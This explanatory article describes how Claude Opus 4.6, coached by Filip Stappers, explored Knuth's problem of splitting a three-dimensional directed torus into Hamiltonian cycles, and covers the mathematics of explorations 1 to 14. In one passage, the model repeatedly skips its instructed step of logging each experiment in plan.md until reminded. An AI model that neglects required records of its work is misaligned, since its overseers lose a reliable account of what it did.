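# How Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted and explored its way to a solution of Knuth's cycle problem

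## The problem and what was known before the session

Knuth's cycle problem belongs to graph theory, the study of networks of points and links. It concerns a family of networks with one-way links, one network for each whole number m above 2. The task is to find a general way to divide each network's links into three closed routes, each passing through every point exactly once. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, came across the problem while writing a book. In late February 2026 his friend Filip Stappers gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from Anthropic, and in about an hour the model found a rule that works for every odd m. The main account of the session is *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), a short note that Knuth wrote on 28 February and revised in March.

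Knuth wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume treatise on algorithms. Stanford University's profile *Donald Knuth* also credits him with the TeX typesetting system and much of the mathematics used to work out how long an algorithm takes. The treatise is unfinished, and new material for Volume 4 comes out in instalments called fascicles. Addison-Wesley published Fascicle 7 of Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* (2025) in March 2025. Knuth posts drafts of later instalments online, including *The Art of Computer Programming, Volume 4 Pre-Fascicle 8A* (2025), whose draft of 4 December 2025 covers "Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles". The cycle problem belongs to this material. Knuth had solved the case m = 3 and, in the answer to an exercise, asked readers for a generalization, which Stappers set out to find.

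### The statement

The problem can be described with three dials, each with positions numbered from 0 to m−1. A setting is the combined positions of all three dials. A move advances one dial by one position, going from m−1 back to 0. The task is to find three round trips that each visit every setting exactly once before returning to the start. At every setting, the three trips must turn different dials.

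In the language of graph theory the settings and moves form a digraph: a set of points (vertices) with one-way links (arcs) between them. The vertices are the m³ triples ijk in which each coordinate runs from 0 to m−1. Three arcs leave each vertex:

ijk → (i+1)jk,  ijk → i(j+1)k,  ijk → ij(k+1),

with all additions modulo m, so that m−1 plus 1 gives 0. Knuth's verb for increasing a coordinate in this way is "bump". When m = 3 there are 27 vertices and 81 arcs. From 021, for example, bumping i leads to 121, bumping j leads to 001 because the 2 wraps round, and bumping k leads to 022.

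A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along arcs that visits every vertex exactly once. One of those for m = 3 begins

000 → 001 → 002 → 012 → 010 → 011 → 021 → 022 → 020 → 120

and has by then covered all nine vertices with i = 0. It goes on through the nine with i = 1 and the nine with i = 2, and from 200 it returns to 000. A Hamiltonian cycle on this grid has 27 arcs, one out of each vertex. A decomposition consists of three Hamiltonian cycles that share no arc, and since 3 × 27 = 81, the three together use up every arc of the digraph. The same count works at every size, with three cycles of m³ arcs each and 3m³ arcs in all.

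Knuth asked for a decomposition for all m > 2. An answer therefore has to give a rule that produces a decomposition for any such m, with a proof that the rule always works, and not just a list of arcs for one case such as m = 7.

### Local choices and a global condition

Since the three cycles must leave each vertex by different arcs, one can describe any decomposition with a direction rule, a table that lists which coordinate each cycle bumps at each vertex. At each vertex, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the three coordinates to the three cycles. The choices at different vertices are independent, so there are 6²⁷ direction rules for m = 3, or about 10²¹. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 30,000 years to check them all. For m = 4 there are 6⁶⁴ rules, about 6 × 10⁴⁹, and for m = 5 the number has 98 digits.

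Very few of these rules give a decomposition. After the session, Knuth counted 4,554 decompositions for m = 3. The three cycles in each can be labeled 0, 1 and 2 in six ways, so 27,324 direction rules succeed, or roughly one in 37 quadrillion. Knuth got the count by solving an exact cover problem: he searched the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 for triples that cover each of the 81 arcs once. A search like this can deal with a small grid completely even when there are too many rules to check one by one, but any finite search stops at some m.

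Most direction rules fail in a way that can be detected by looking at each vertex and its immediate neighbours. For example, the arc that bumps j at 100 and the arc that bumps i at 010 both end at 110. If a direction rule gives both arcs to cycle 0, that cycle enters 110 twice and must miss some other vertex. This can happen even though the rule properly assigns the three coordinates to the three cycles at both 100 and 010.

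A rule without such a fault may still be useless. SangHyun Park of Yonsei University, who independently proved a theorem about the same problem, gives the simplest example in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026). He starts from the rule that cycle 0 always bumps i, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k. Every arc belongs to exactly one cycle, and each cycle enters and leaves every vertex exactly once. But when m = 3, cycle 0 runs 000 → 100 → 200 → 000 and closes after three steps. The "cycle" is nine separate triangles, and for general m it is m² loops of length m. Since nothing is wrong at any vertex, one has to follow the route until it closes and count the steps to discover the failure.

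The problem is hard to solve piece by piece because whether a route forms one loop or many depends on the whole table. Changing a handful of entries can join loops together or break a long one apart far from the change.

It also means that a method that works at one size may not work at the next. Knuth took the m = 3 cycle whose first steps appear above and applied its choices to m = 5, in effect treating every value between the first and the last like the middle value 1. The pattern looks just as regular on the larger grid, but the route from 000 returns to 000 after 75 steps, leaving 50 of the 125 vertices unvisited.

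### The cases already settled

Knuth's question starts at m = 3 because the smallest grid, m = 2, has no solution. In that grid, bumping a coordinate twice returns it to its original value, so the digraph is a cube with a pair of opposite arcs along each of its 12 edges. Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that these 24 arcs cannot be split into three Hamiltonian cycles. Brute force can confirm this, since there are only 6⁸ = 1,679,616 ways to assign the arcs leaving each vertex to the three cycles.

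Knuth solved m = 3 himself. Stappers then found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16.

| m | Vertices | Arcs | Possible direction rules | Known before the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 1,679,616 | No decomposition exists (Aubert and Schneider) |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | about 10²¹ | Solution by Knuth |
| 4 | 64 | 192 | about 6 × 10⁴⁹ | Solution by Stappers |
| 5 | 125 | 375 | about 2 × 10⁹⁷ | Solution by Stappers |
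| 16 | 4,096 | 12,288 | about 10³¹⁸⁷ | Solution by Stappers |

Knuth concluded that decompositions very probably exist for every m above 2. The inference is reasonable, because decompositions had been found for fourteen consecutive sizes, both odd and even. The failure at m = 2 looked like an exception of the kind often seen in very small cases, which allow too few arrangements.

The fourteen solutions did not provide a general method. Stappers's solution for m = 16 is in effect a table of 4,096 entries, and it does not show how to fill in the 4,913 entries needed for m = 17. Comparing the tables might not reveal a pattern even if one existed, because a search stops at the first solution it finds. There are 4,554 solutions for m = 3 alone, and there is no reason to expect the one found for m = 7 to resemble the one found for m = 8. Someone still had to find solutions that shared a pattern,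 then prove that the pattern continues indefinitely.

### Earlier theorems on products of directed cycles

Mathematicians had long studied close relatives of this digraph. A directed cycle is a ring of points with arcs all running the same way, like one of the dials above. In the Cartesian product of several directed cycles, each vertex consists of one position on every ring, and each arc advances one ring by one step. Knuth's digraph is the product of three directed cycles of the same length m.

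If the links run both ways, the theory is comfortable. Park's introduction recalls that Kotzig proved that the product of two undirected cycles always splits into Hamiltonian cycles, and that Foregger extended the result to products of several. One-way links are less forgiving. The product of two directed cycles need not contain even one Hamiltonian cycle, as Trotter and Erdős (1978), in *When the Cartesian Product of Directed Cycles is Hamiltonian*, showed with an exact criterion. Let the cycles have lengths n₁ and n₂, and let d be the greatest common divisor of the two. The product has a Hamiltonian cycle if and only if d is at least 2 and one can write d = d₁ + d₂, with d₁ and d₂ positive, so that n₁ shares no factor with d₁ and n₂ shares none with d₂. Rings of lengths 2 and 3 fail at once, because d = 1. Two rings of equal length m always pass: take d₁ = 1 and d₂ = m−1. (The criterion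 was older than its authors knew. According to Austin, Gavlas and Witte (2001), Rankin had given it implicitly thirty years before, and graph theorists had not noticed.)

The same paper gives a good reason not to rely too heavily on small cases. For every d from 2 to 15, suitable d₁ and d₂ exist whatever the lengths of the rings, but this fails at d = 16. Trotter and Erdős took rings of lengths 880 and 4,368, whose greatest common divisor is 16. Since 880 = 2⁴ × 5 × 11, d₁ can only be 1, 3, 7, 9 or 13. The corresponding values of d₂ are 15, 13, 9, 7 and 3, and each shares a factor with 4,368 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7 × 13. Nobody had a particular reason to expect a similar failure in Knuth's related problem, but Stappers's evidence could not exclude one.

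Curran and Witte proved in 1985 that the product of three or more directed cycles, each with at least two points, always has a Hamiltonian cycle. Their theorem applies to Knuth's digraph at every m, including m = 2, where no decomposition exists. The theorem does not guarantee a decomposition because, after one Hamiltonian cycle is removed, the two remaining arcs from each vertex must also form two more Hamiltonian cycles.

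Also in 1985, Keating determined when the product of two directed cycles splits into two Hamiltonian cycles. Bogdanowicz later studied how to split products into directed cycles of equal length, and found Hamiltonian cycles under certain arithmetic conditions. The result closest to Knuth's question is in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles* (2022, published in a journal in 2025), and concerns Hamiltonian paths, which visit every vertex once but need not return to their start. Darijani, Miraftab and Morris proved that every product of two directed cycles has two Hamiltonian paths with no arc in common, which answered a question J. A. Gallian had asked in 1985. They proved the same for every product of four or more directed cycles, but for only some products of three.

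Knuth's digraph is a product of three cycles, but his problem differs from finding two disjoint Hamiltonian paths. Two such paths use 2(m³−1) of the 3m³ arcs, and the remaining arcs can form any pattern, whereas a decomposition into Hamiltonian cycles must use every arc. Deleting one arc from each cycle of a decomposition gives three disjoint paths, but two disjoint paths cannot always be extended to a decomposition. Knuth had missed this paper when he posed his problem, and he notes that the paper does not solve it. The three-cycle case for paths stayed open until May 2026, when Park (2026), in *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs*, proved it for cycles of any lengths.

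Before the session, theorems covered one Hamiltonian cycle in three dimensions, full decompositions in two dimensions, and pairs of paths in most dimensions. Park places the three-ring decomposition at the boundary between these results. It was a natural next question, and the field already had many techniques.

### The age of the problem

Knuth said he had been working on the problem for "several weeks", but some reports of the session made it much older. The headline of logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026) overstates its age by about thirty years, though the article reprints Knuth's statement. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solves Hamiltonian Cycle Problem* calls it "a longstanding problem in computer science". The dates of Knuth's software are consistent with his account. His program that lists all Hamiltonian cycles of a directed graph is dated February 2025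 on his Stanford University page, *Programs to Read*, and he extended his newer enumeration programs to directed graphs only in December 2025.

The problem was open only in the sense that Knuth did not know the answer, had not found one in print and had put the question to his readers. No specialists are known to have tried the general problem and given up, so its difficulty was untested, unlike that of a famous conjecture. It is understandable to mistake it for a long-standing open problem, since the surrounding theory goes back decades and the m = 2 result is from 1982.

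### The model, and Knuth's opinion of its predecessors

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, about three weeks before the session. Knuth calls it a "hybrid reasoning model", meaning a language model that can either reply directly or work through a long chain of reasoning first. In its announcement, Anthropic emphasized programming and long tasks, saying that the model planned more carefully than its predecessor, could work on its own for longer, and was better at finding errors in its own code. The model could also summarize earlier parts of a long job when it ran short of space for text. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the research group Epoch AI, the model ranked second of 156 at its release on the group's index, which combines many benchmarks. It has since dropped to 42nd of 248.

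Knuth already had reason to be wary of answers from AI. In April 2023 he wrote twenty questions for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and had a graduate student type them in. Knuth (2023) published the answers with his comments, which he had written in a letter to Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica. He was impressed by the prose, which he thought "way better than 99% of copy that people actually write", but often not by the content. Asked how many chapters there are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, ChatGPT described 51 chapters and an epilogue, but the book has 77 chapters and no epilogue. On a question about binomial coefficients, a subject on which Knuth is an authority, it misreported Mathematica's output and then rejected the correct value. The confident tone troubled him because it made invented facts almost impossible to spot for anyone who did not already know the answer.

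When Wolfram gave one of Knuth's programming questions to the newer GPT-4 that May, Knuth called the reply the best possible answer. But he had decided to leave research on such systems to others and to spend his own time on "concepts that are authentic and trustworthy". He told Wolfram the topic was "emphatically not for me". Three years later, Stappers rather than Knuth thought of giving the cycle problem to a language model.

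## How Stappers set up and steered the session

Stappers gave the model Knuth's problem in Knuth's own words and told it to keep a written log. Knuth prints both texts in his note. The rest of what Stappers typed is known only in summary, from what he told Knuth afterwards, and he does not seem to have published his own account.

### The problem as the model received it

The three-line problem statement consists of a definition of the digraph and a request to "find a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles" for all m > 2. Stappers did not adapt it for a language model. The word "Hamiltonian" does not appear in it, so the model had to infer that the three cycles must be Hamiltonian, which it did in its opening entry.

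The wording also left out the solutions that Knuth and Stappers already had for single sizes. Stappers apparently did not supply his tables separately either, since the model spent several explorations in the log searching for its own solutions at m = 3 and m = 4.

Knuth asked for a decomposition for all m above 2, so a rule for odd m answers only half of his question. Nothing in the wording suggested treating odd and even sizes separately. The model did not give a proof, which Knuth had not asked for. It took his request for a "general" decomposition to mean a rule, not a program that searches for a new solution at each size. After exploration 25, it concluded that random search could find solutions but "cannot give a general construction".

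### The working loop

Stappers told the model to write its test programs as numbered Python files (exploreXX.py) and keep its notes in plan.md. The model had to update plan.md immediately after every run, without exception. The instruction ended with "Do not start the next exploration until the previous one is documented here."

A model that follows this instruction works in a loop:

1. It forms an idea, for example that the direction rule depends only on the sum i+j+k.
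2. It writes a short program to test the idea, or to search for solutions of that form.
3. It runs the program and reads the output.
4. It records the method and the result in plan.md.
5. It chooses the next idea in the light of what the file now contains.

The entry for exploration 2 shows what step 4 produced. It records the method (a brute-force search), the size (m = 3) and the reason for giving up (the search ran too slowly).

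The loop suits this problem because a program can test a proposed direction rule without the model's help, by following each of the three cycles and counting its steps. The model's check of its final rule for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 took only 7,665 steps.

The model reached exploration 31 about an hour after the session began, so each exploration took just under two minutes on average, including reasoning, writing and running the program, and updating the log. Most of the programs must have been small, and no search can have run for very long.

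### What a log does for a language model

A language model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. In a session like this one, the context holds the problem, the instructions, the model's reasoning, its programs and their output. The model has no other memory of the work. When the context fills up, the surrounding software has to drop or condense older text, and any new conversation starts with an empty context. A file on disk survives both, and the model can read it again.

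An engineer at Anthropic described the problem in a 2026 article about getting Claude to build complete software applications over several hours. The article is not about Stappers's session, but the mechanism is general. Models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context fills, and some begin to wrap up too early when they approach what they treat as its limit. One remedy is compaction, in which the software summarizes the earlier text and the same run continues. Another is a reset, which clears the context and starts a new run with only a document describing the state of the work and the next steps.

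How much of this helps depends on the model. The engineer found resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but dropped them with Claude Opus 4.5, relying on compaction instead. With Opus 4.6, the model Stappers used, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages. Those projects ran for hours, so Stappers's hour-long session may not have filled the model's context, although printed search results can fill a context quickly. The log may have been most useful when something crashed.

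In effect, Stappers asked for a handoff document that was always up to date. If the model writes each entry before it starts the next program, a crash can lose at most the exploration in progress, rather than every program run since the last entry.

Failed attempts are worth recording too, because a model that starts again without them may test the same formulas twice. Most of the early entries concern ideas that did not work. But a short entry leaves out detail. A solution for m = 4 is a table of 64 choices, and a line reporting that a search found one does not contain the table. This kind of detail mattered late in the session, in exploration 30, when the model went back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticed the pattern that led to the final rule. Knuth does not report whether the model still had that solution in its context, read it from a file or computed it again.

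### Restarts and reminders

Stappers told Knuth that Claude sometimes stopped on random errors, and that some earlier search results were lost when he restarted it. Knuth does not explain the errors, which could have come from the model, the software around it or the connection to Anthropic's servers. He also does not say how Stappers restarted Claude, who may have opened a new conversation with an empty context or relaunched the software and resumed the old one. The log evidently did not contain all the results, either because Claude had not yet written the missing ones down or because it had written only a summary of them.

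Stappers also had to remind Claude "again and again", after every two or three test programs, to document its progress in the log. If each exploration involved one program, that makes ten to fifteen reminders in the hour.

The instruction was therefore not enough by itself, even though Stappers had put parts of it in capitals. Claude produced the ideas and the programs, but it carried out the fourth step of the loop consistently only because Stappers enforced it. It is unclear why Claude kept skipping that step. The instruction may have had less effect as programs and their output accumulated after it in the context. After a restart, the new conversation would have lacked the instruction until Stappers repeated it.

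The Anthropic engineer advises developers to treat each piece of support around a model as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and to test it by removing the piece. Stappers in effect ran a rough version of this test whenever he stopped reminding Claude to record its results, because Claude then went on to the next experiment without recording the last one.

The reminders may also have helped with the mathematics, because summarizing a failed attempt gave the model a chance to work out why it failed. The entry for exploration 25 ended with "Need pure math", and the model then changed its approach. It might have done the same without a log, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model's work on the problem with and without one.

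### Whether Stappers gave mathematical help

Knuth calls Stappers's contribution "guidance/coaching", and the only guidance he describes is the instruction about the log. He reports no mathematical hint for the odd case. There is no sign that Stappers suggested grouping the vertices by i+j+k, told the model to give up random search or pointed it back to exploration 20.

Stappers may have given hints that the record does not mention, since Knuth heard the story from him and set out to tell it briefly. Even from a neutral request to try something else, the model can infer that its current approach looks unpromising. The word "coaching" does not establish whether Stappers gave hints either. Knuth (2026), in *Recent News*, uses it again for work in May, when Stappers and Tomas Rokicki coached OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to three improvements on a note that Knuth had written in 2020, but he does not explain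 there how much mathematics the coaching involved.

Still, the lack of any reported technical advice from the first session is some evidence that Stappers gave none. When he returned to the even sizes on 2 March, he did advise using a constraint solver, and he told Knuth about it the next day. He would probably have mentioned similar advice from the first session had he given any then.

Hacker News commenters disagreed about Stappers's role. One summarized the session as some thirty explorations "with careful human guidance". Another called this an overstatement and compared him to a manager who looks in now and then to keep the work going. The second description fits the reported facts better, at least for the mathematics, but it understates how often he had to step in, which matters for any claim that the model worked alone.

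### The dates

In the opening lines of his note, dated 28 February 2026, Knuth wrote that he had learned of the solution "yesterday", 27 February. He did not date the session, but it cannot have taken place before 5 February, when Anthropic released the model. Stappers tested the program at larger sizes and then quickly passed the result on, so the session probably took place on 27 February or shortly before.

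Knuth revised the note on 2, 6 and 16 March, and on 6 March he added postscripts about later work by Stappers and others. His account of the session is the same in all three versions. Stappers wrote to him on 3 March about the even sizes, so he could have corrected the account then. This makes it somewhat more credible, although it is still second-hand. Faisal (2026) reported in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* that Knuth also told the story in his Christmas lecture at Stanford on 3 December.

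### What the note leaves out

Knuth did not publish a transcript. He describes 15 of the 31 explorations individually and mentions the others only briefly or not at all. After exploration 5, for instance, he refers to several other approaches, and the next exploration he identifies by number is 15. The log extracts he quotes are summaries written by the model, and he had to correct a formula in one of them.

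| Part of the session | What Knuth reports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The problem and the instruction about plan.md | Anything else Stappers typed at the start |
| Explorations | 15 of 31, with extracts from the log | The complete log and the original Python programs |
| Restarts | Claude stopped on random errors, and some results disappeared | How many restarts, when, and which results |
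| Reminders | Stappers gave them after every two or three programs | Their wording |
| Time | About one hour to exploration 31 | The starting time and the share spent running programs |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | The interface, settings, token use, cost and web access |

Some of these gaps make the session hard to repeat. Commenters on Hacker News wondered whether Stappers had used claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, or Claude Code, its programming tool, which works with files on the user's computer. Stappers later complained that Claude could no longer "write and run explore programs correctly", so the model evidently ran its own programs, but this doesn't show which product he used. Knuth also does not report how much reasoning Stappers allowed the model. Another commenter noted that figures were missing for cost and for tokens, the word fragments that models process and companies charge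 for. Without these figures, nobody can compare the hour of machine work with the weeks Knuth had spent.

Web access matters because a model that can search the web might find a published solution or a useful technique. One commenter suggested that mathematicians might already have solved the problem under another name, but no such solution has come to light. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (Park, 2026) extends the decomposition to any number of dials, and its survey of previous work mentions no general solution for three dials from before 2026. The model therefore seems unlikely to have copied a complete answer, whether or not it could search. It may still have looked up related methods or recalled them from training.

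Knuth also does not mention whether Stappers had tried the problem on Claude or another model before the successful session. One Hacker News reader attributed the result to luck and thought other attempts might have failed. Without a count of attempts, nobody can estimate how often the same prompt would lead to a solution.

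## Explorations 1 to 14: simple formulas and serpentine routes

None of the early explorations that Knuth describes produced a decomposition, and the log extracts he quotes mostly record failures without explaining them. A few lines of arithmetic explain several of these failures, and in one case show that something Claude noted as difficult was impossible.

### A permutation at every vertex

Claude began by restating the problem. It numbered the coordinates i, j and k as 0, 1 and 2, and looked for a direction rule in the form of a function, sigma, that assigns a permutation of {0, 1, 2} to every vertex. The digit in position c of the permutation is the coordinate that cycle c bumps. For example, if sigma is 210 at some vertex, cycle 0 bumps k there, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps i.

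Since a permutation contains each digit once, the three cycles always leave a vertex by different arcs, so Claude only had to make each cycle a single loop. Park's independent proof starts from the same formulation, which suggests that it is the natural one for this problem and not a major discovery. Claude's final program still picks a permutation at each vertex.

### One function for all three cycles

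Claude first guessed that a single function g could define all three cycles. At each vertex v, g(v) is 0, 1 or 2, and cycle c bumps coordinate (c + g(v)) mod 3. The permutation is then 012 where g is 0, 120 where g is 1, and 201 where g is 2. Using only three of the six permutations cuts the number of tables for m = 3 from about 10²¹ to 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. A simple formula for g that worked for every m would have answered Knuth's question.

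Claude tested linear formulas, in which g is a weighted sum of i, j and k taken mod 3, and some quadratic ones. It recorded that "No linear or simple quadratic g works."

The formula g = i+j+k shows how such a rule can look healthy and still fail. Take m = 3. Cycle 0 bumps i where the sum of the coordinates is 0 mod 3, j where it is 1, and k where it is 2. From 000 it runs

000 → 100 → 110 → 111 → 211 → 221 → 222 → 022 → 002 → 000

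and closes after 9 steps instead of 27. Any three consecutive moves bump each coordinate once, so they add 1 to all three coordinates, and three such rounds bring the route back to where it started. The same thing happens from every other vertex. Cycle 0 is really three separate loops of nine.

For m = 3, all 27 linear formulas g = pi + qj + rk can be checked by hand. Three arcs end at each vertex w. The arc that bumps i comes from a vertex where g is smaller by p, so it belongs to cycle p − g(w), mod 3. Similarly, the arcs that bump j and k belong to cycles q + 1 − g(w) and r + 2 − g(w). These must be three different cycles, so p, q + 1 and r + 2 must all differ mod 3. Only six formulas meet this condition. The formula g = i, for instance, fails because the arcs from 010 to 110 and from 100 to 110 would both belong to cycle 0.

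The six that pass all produce short loops:

| g, mod 3 | Steps before cycle 0, starting at 000, closes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| j + 2k | 3 |
| i + 2j | 6 |
| 2i + k | 6 |
| i + j + k | 9 |
| 2i + 2j + 2k | 9 |

Adding a constant to g only renumbers the cycles, so it does not help.

Claude tested only a small fraction of the possible functions g. For m = 3 there are 7.6 trillion, of which 59,049 can be written as formulas of degree two or lower, and Claude tried only the "simple" ones. A more complicated g might have worked, but as far as Knuth reports, Claude did not return to the question. It did not need to, because the rule it found later also uses the permutations 210 and 102, which no choice of g can produce.

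### A search without pruning

In exploration 2, Claude set aside formulas and wrote a program to look for any solution at m = 3. The program used depth-first search, filling in the table by choosing a permutation for one vertex at a time. When it could go no further, it returned to the most recent choice and tried the next permutation there. Claude concluded, "Too slow without good pruning."

Pruning means abandoning a partly filled table as soon as it contains a fault. For example, if the first two entries, at 100 and 010, both send cycle 0 into 110, no choice of entries at the other 25 vertices can fix this. A program that checks only complete tables would try all 6²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁹) ways to fill those vertices before changing either of the first two entries.

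The run was therefore slow because of the program, not because m = 3 is hard to search. In exploration 18, Claude solved the same case in a tenth of a second with a backtracking program that went through the vertices layer by layer. A faster search would not have settled much at this stage anyway, since it could only have produced one more solution for m = 3, which Knuth had already solved.

### The serpentine in two dimensions

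Claude next reduced the problem to two coordinates. On an m × m grid, each vertex is a pair ij with two outgoing arcs, which Claude labeled 0 (bump the first coordinate) and 1 (bump the second). The task was then to split the arcs into two Hamiltonian cycles. Claude proposed bumping the first coordinate m−1 times and the second once, and doing all of that m times. It wrote this route as [0ᵐ⁻¹ 1]ᵐ, where exponents mean repetition, and called it a serpentine.

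For m = 3 the moves are 0, 0, 1, repeated three times:

00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 00

The route visits all nine vertices. It bumps the second coordinate at just three of them, 20, 11 and 02. The complement consists of the arcs left over, so it bumps the second coordinate everywhere except at those three vertices, where it bumps the first:

00 → 01 → 02 → 12 → 10 → 11 → 21 → 22 → 20 → 00

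This route also visits all nine. It is the same serpentine with the two coordinates exchanged.

This argument works for general m, not only m = 3. Each round of m moves lowers the first coordinate by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the route returns to its starting point only after m rounds, having passed through all m² vertices. The complement shifts by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Park later gave essentially this proof for every m ≥ 2. Claude's formula was already general too, but in its log Claude claimed the result only for m = 3, which puzzled Knuth.

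Knuth was impressed by this exploration, mainly because Claude recognized the grid as a Cayley digraph. The vertices of such a digraph are the elements of a group, here pairs of numbers added modulo m, and every arc adds one of a few fixed elements, called generators. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, a reader's commentary, also calls the step mathematically non-trivial. But it is routine for specialists. *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles* describes the identification as well known, and Keating's 1985 criterion already implied that the grid formed by two rings of equal length always splits into Hamiltonian cycles. Claude had found or remembered a standard fact and written it in a form it could build on.

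The two-dimensional case is also much easier than it looks, for a reason that goes back to an observation by Rankin. Suppose a Hamiltonian cycle on the 3 × 3 grid bumps the first coordinate at 10 and so arrives at 20. The only other arc into 20 bumps the second coordinate at 22. The cycle can enter 20 only once, so it must bump the first coordinate at 22 and arrive at 02. By the same reasoning, it must also bump the first coordinate at 01. The choice at 10 therefore determines the choices at 22 and 01, the other two vertices on the diagonal where i+j is 1 mod 3.

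A Hamiltonian cycle on an m × m grid is therefore determined by m independent choices, one for each diagonal. If it bumps the second coordinate on t of the diagonals, each round of m moves shifts the first coordinate by −t and the second by t, modulo m. The cycle reaches every vertex if and only if t and m have no common factor. The complement bumps the second coordinate on the other m−t diagonals, and if t has no factor in common with m, neither has m−t. So removing any Hamiltonian cycle from a square grid leaves arcs that form another, which is why Claude's complement worked for m = 3.

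### The serpentine in three dimensions

With a third coordinate, that guarantee disappears. In exploration 4 Claude extended the serpentine to the full problem, and its log gives the route as [0ᵐ⁻¹ 1]ᵐ⁻¹ [0ᵐ⁻¹ 2]ᵐ. Knuth treats this as a typographical error, and it must be one: for m = 3 the printed formula has only 15 moves, where a Hamiltonian cycle needs 27. His corrected version is

[[0ᵐ⁻¹ 1]ᵐ⁻¹ 0ᵐ⁻¹ 2]ᵐ

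For m = 3 this means 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, repeated three times. The first eight moves take the route through all nine vertices with k = 0, and the ninth bumps k:

000 → 100 → 200 → 210 → 010 → 110 → 120 → 220 → 020 → 021

The next nine moves cover k = 1 in the same way, and the last nine cover k = 2 and return to 000.

Knuth recognized the route as the modular m-ary Gray code, which he had described in Volume 4A of *The Art of Computer Programming*. A Gray code lists all strings of a given length so that each differs from the one before it in a single digit. *Generating m-Ary Gray Codes and Related Algorithms* (Bouyuklieva, Bouyukliev and colleagues, 2024) defines the modular kind as one in which the digit that changes always goes up by 1, with m−1 followed by 0. With decimal digits, the list runs 000, 001, and so on to 009, then 019, then 010. Each change is a bump in Knuth's sense,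 and one more bump turns the last string into the first, so the list is a Hamiltonian cycle of his digraph.

Claude thus had one correct cycle for every m, odd or even, and needed two more from the remaining arcs. After it deleted the serpentine, each vertex had two outgoing and two incoming arcs. Claude described this remainder as having "rigid structure making decomposition difficult."

### Why the remainder cannot be split

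The rigidity is easiest to see by writing the serpentine as a direction rule. Let s = (i+j+k) mod m. The route starts at s = 0, and every move raises s by 1 modulo m. Every m-th move bumps j or k instead of i, so these bumps occur only where s = m−1. Which of the two it bumps depends on whether i is 0.

| Vertices | The serpentine bumps | Arcs left for the other two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| s not equal to m−1 | i | j and k |
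| s = m−1 and i not 0 | j | i and k |
| s = m−1 and i = 0 | k | i and j |

Call the two missing cycles A and B, and take m = 3. At 002 one of them must bump i; let it be A, which then arrives at 102. The other remaining arc into 102 bumps k at 101. A cannot enter 102 twice, so B takes that arc and A must bump i at 101, arriving at 201. The other remaining arc into 201 comes from 200, so A must bump i at 200 too. The chain continues through

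002, 101, 200, 020, 122, 221, 011, 110, 212

and returns to 002. These are all nine vertices with s = 2. One decision at 002 has forced A to bump i at every one of them, which leaves B with no i-bump there. At the other 18 vertices the serpentine has already used the arc that bumps i. B therefore never changes i at all, and a route that never changes i cannot leave the nine vertices on which it started.

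The argument works for every m, so no decomposition can contain the three-dimensional serpentine as one of its cycles. Each link of the chain raises i by 1 and lowers k by 1, except that it lowers j instead of k when i wraps round to 0. After m links, i is back at its old value, j has gone down by 1 and k has gone up by 1, so the chain visits all m² vertices with s = m−1 before it closes.

Similar chains link the vertices with s = 0 and s = 1 in groups of three. For m = 3, the chains leave seven independent yes-or-no decisions in total. The remaining arcs can be split between A and B in 2²⁷ (about 134 million) ways, but only 2⁷ = 128 of them bring each cycle into each vertex exactly once, and all 128 fail for the reason just given. Park calls such chains alternating cycles and uses them constructively, since exchanging two cycles' arcs along a whole chain never creates a collision.

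In exploration 5 Claude searched the remainder anyway. Knuth reports only that it found some cycles, without giving their lengths, and that they did not work out. The search could well have looked promising, because the remainder does contain Hamiltonian cycles. For m = 3, one of them visits all 27 vertices by bumping i when s = 2, j when s and i are both 0, and k otherwise. This cycle shares no arc with the serpentine, but the arcs left over never change i, so they cannot form a third Hamiltonian cycle.

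Nothing in Knuth's account suggests that Claude worked out this impossibility, which rules out keeping the serpentine unaltered as one of the three cycles. Claude returned to the route in exploration 27, using it as the basis for all three cycles at once, and came close to a solution. The two-dimensional version, which Claude took up again in exploration 21, was more useful.

### Explorations 6 to 14

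Knuth only summarizes these nine explorations and gives one example, in which Claude studied the choices at vertices on the hyperplane i+j+k ≡ −1, meaning s = m−1. He adds that nothing promising turned up. It is unknown how many of the nine dealt with this hyperplane or what the others tried.

The choice of hyperplane makes sense after the serpentine routes, though Knuth does not explain it. The two-dimensional route bumps its second coordinate only where i+j ≡ −1, and the three-dimensional one bumps a coordinate other than i only where i+j+k ≡ −1. Claude may have hoped to confine the difficult choices to that set. If the rule were fixed everywhere else, only nine entries would remain to be chosen for m = 3. That leaves 6⁹, or about 10 million, combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

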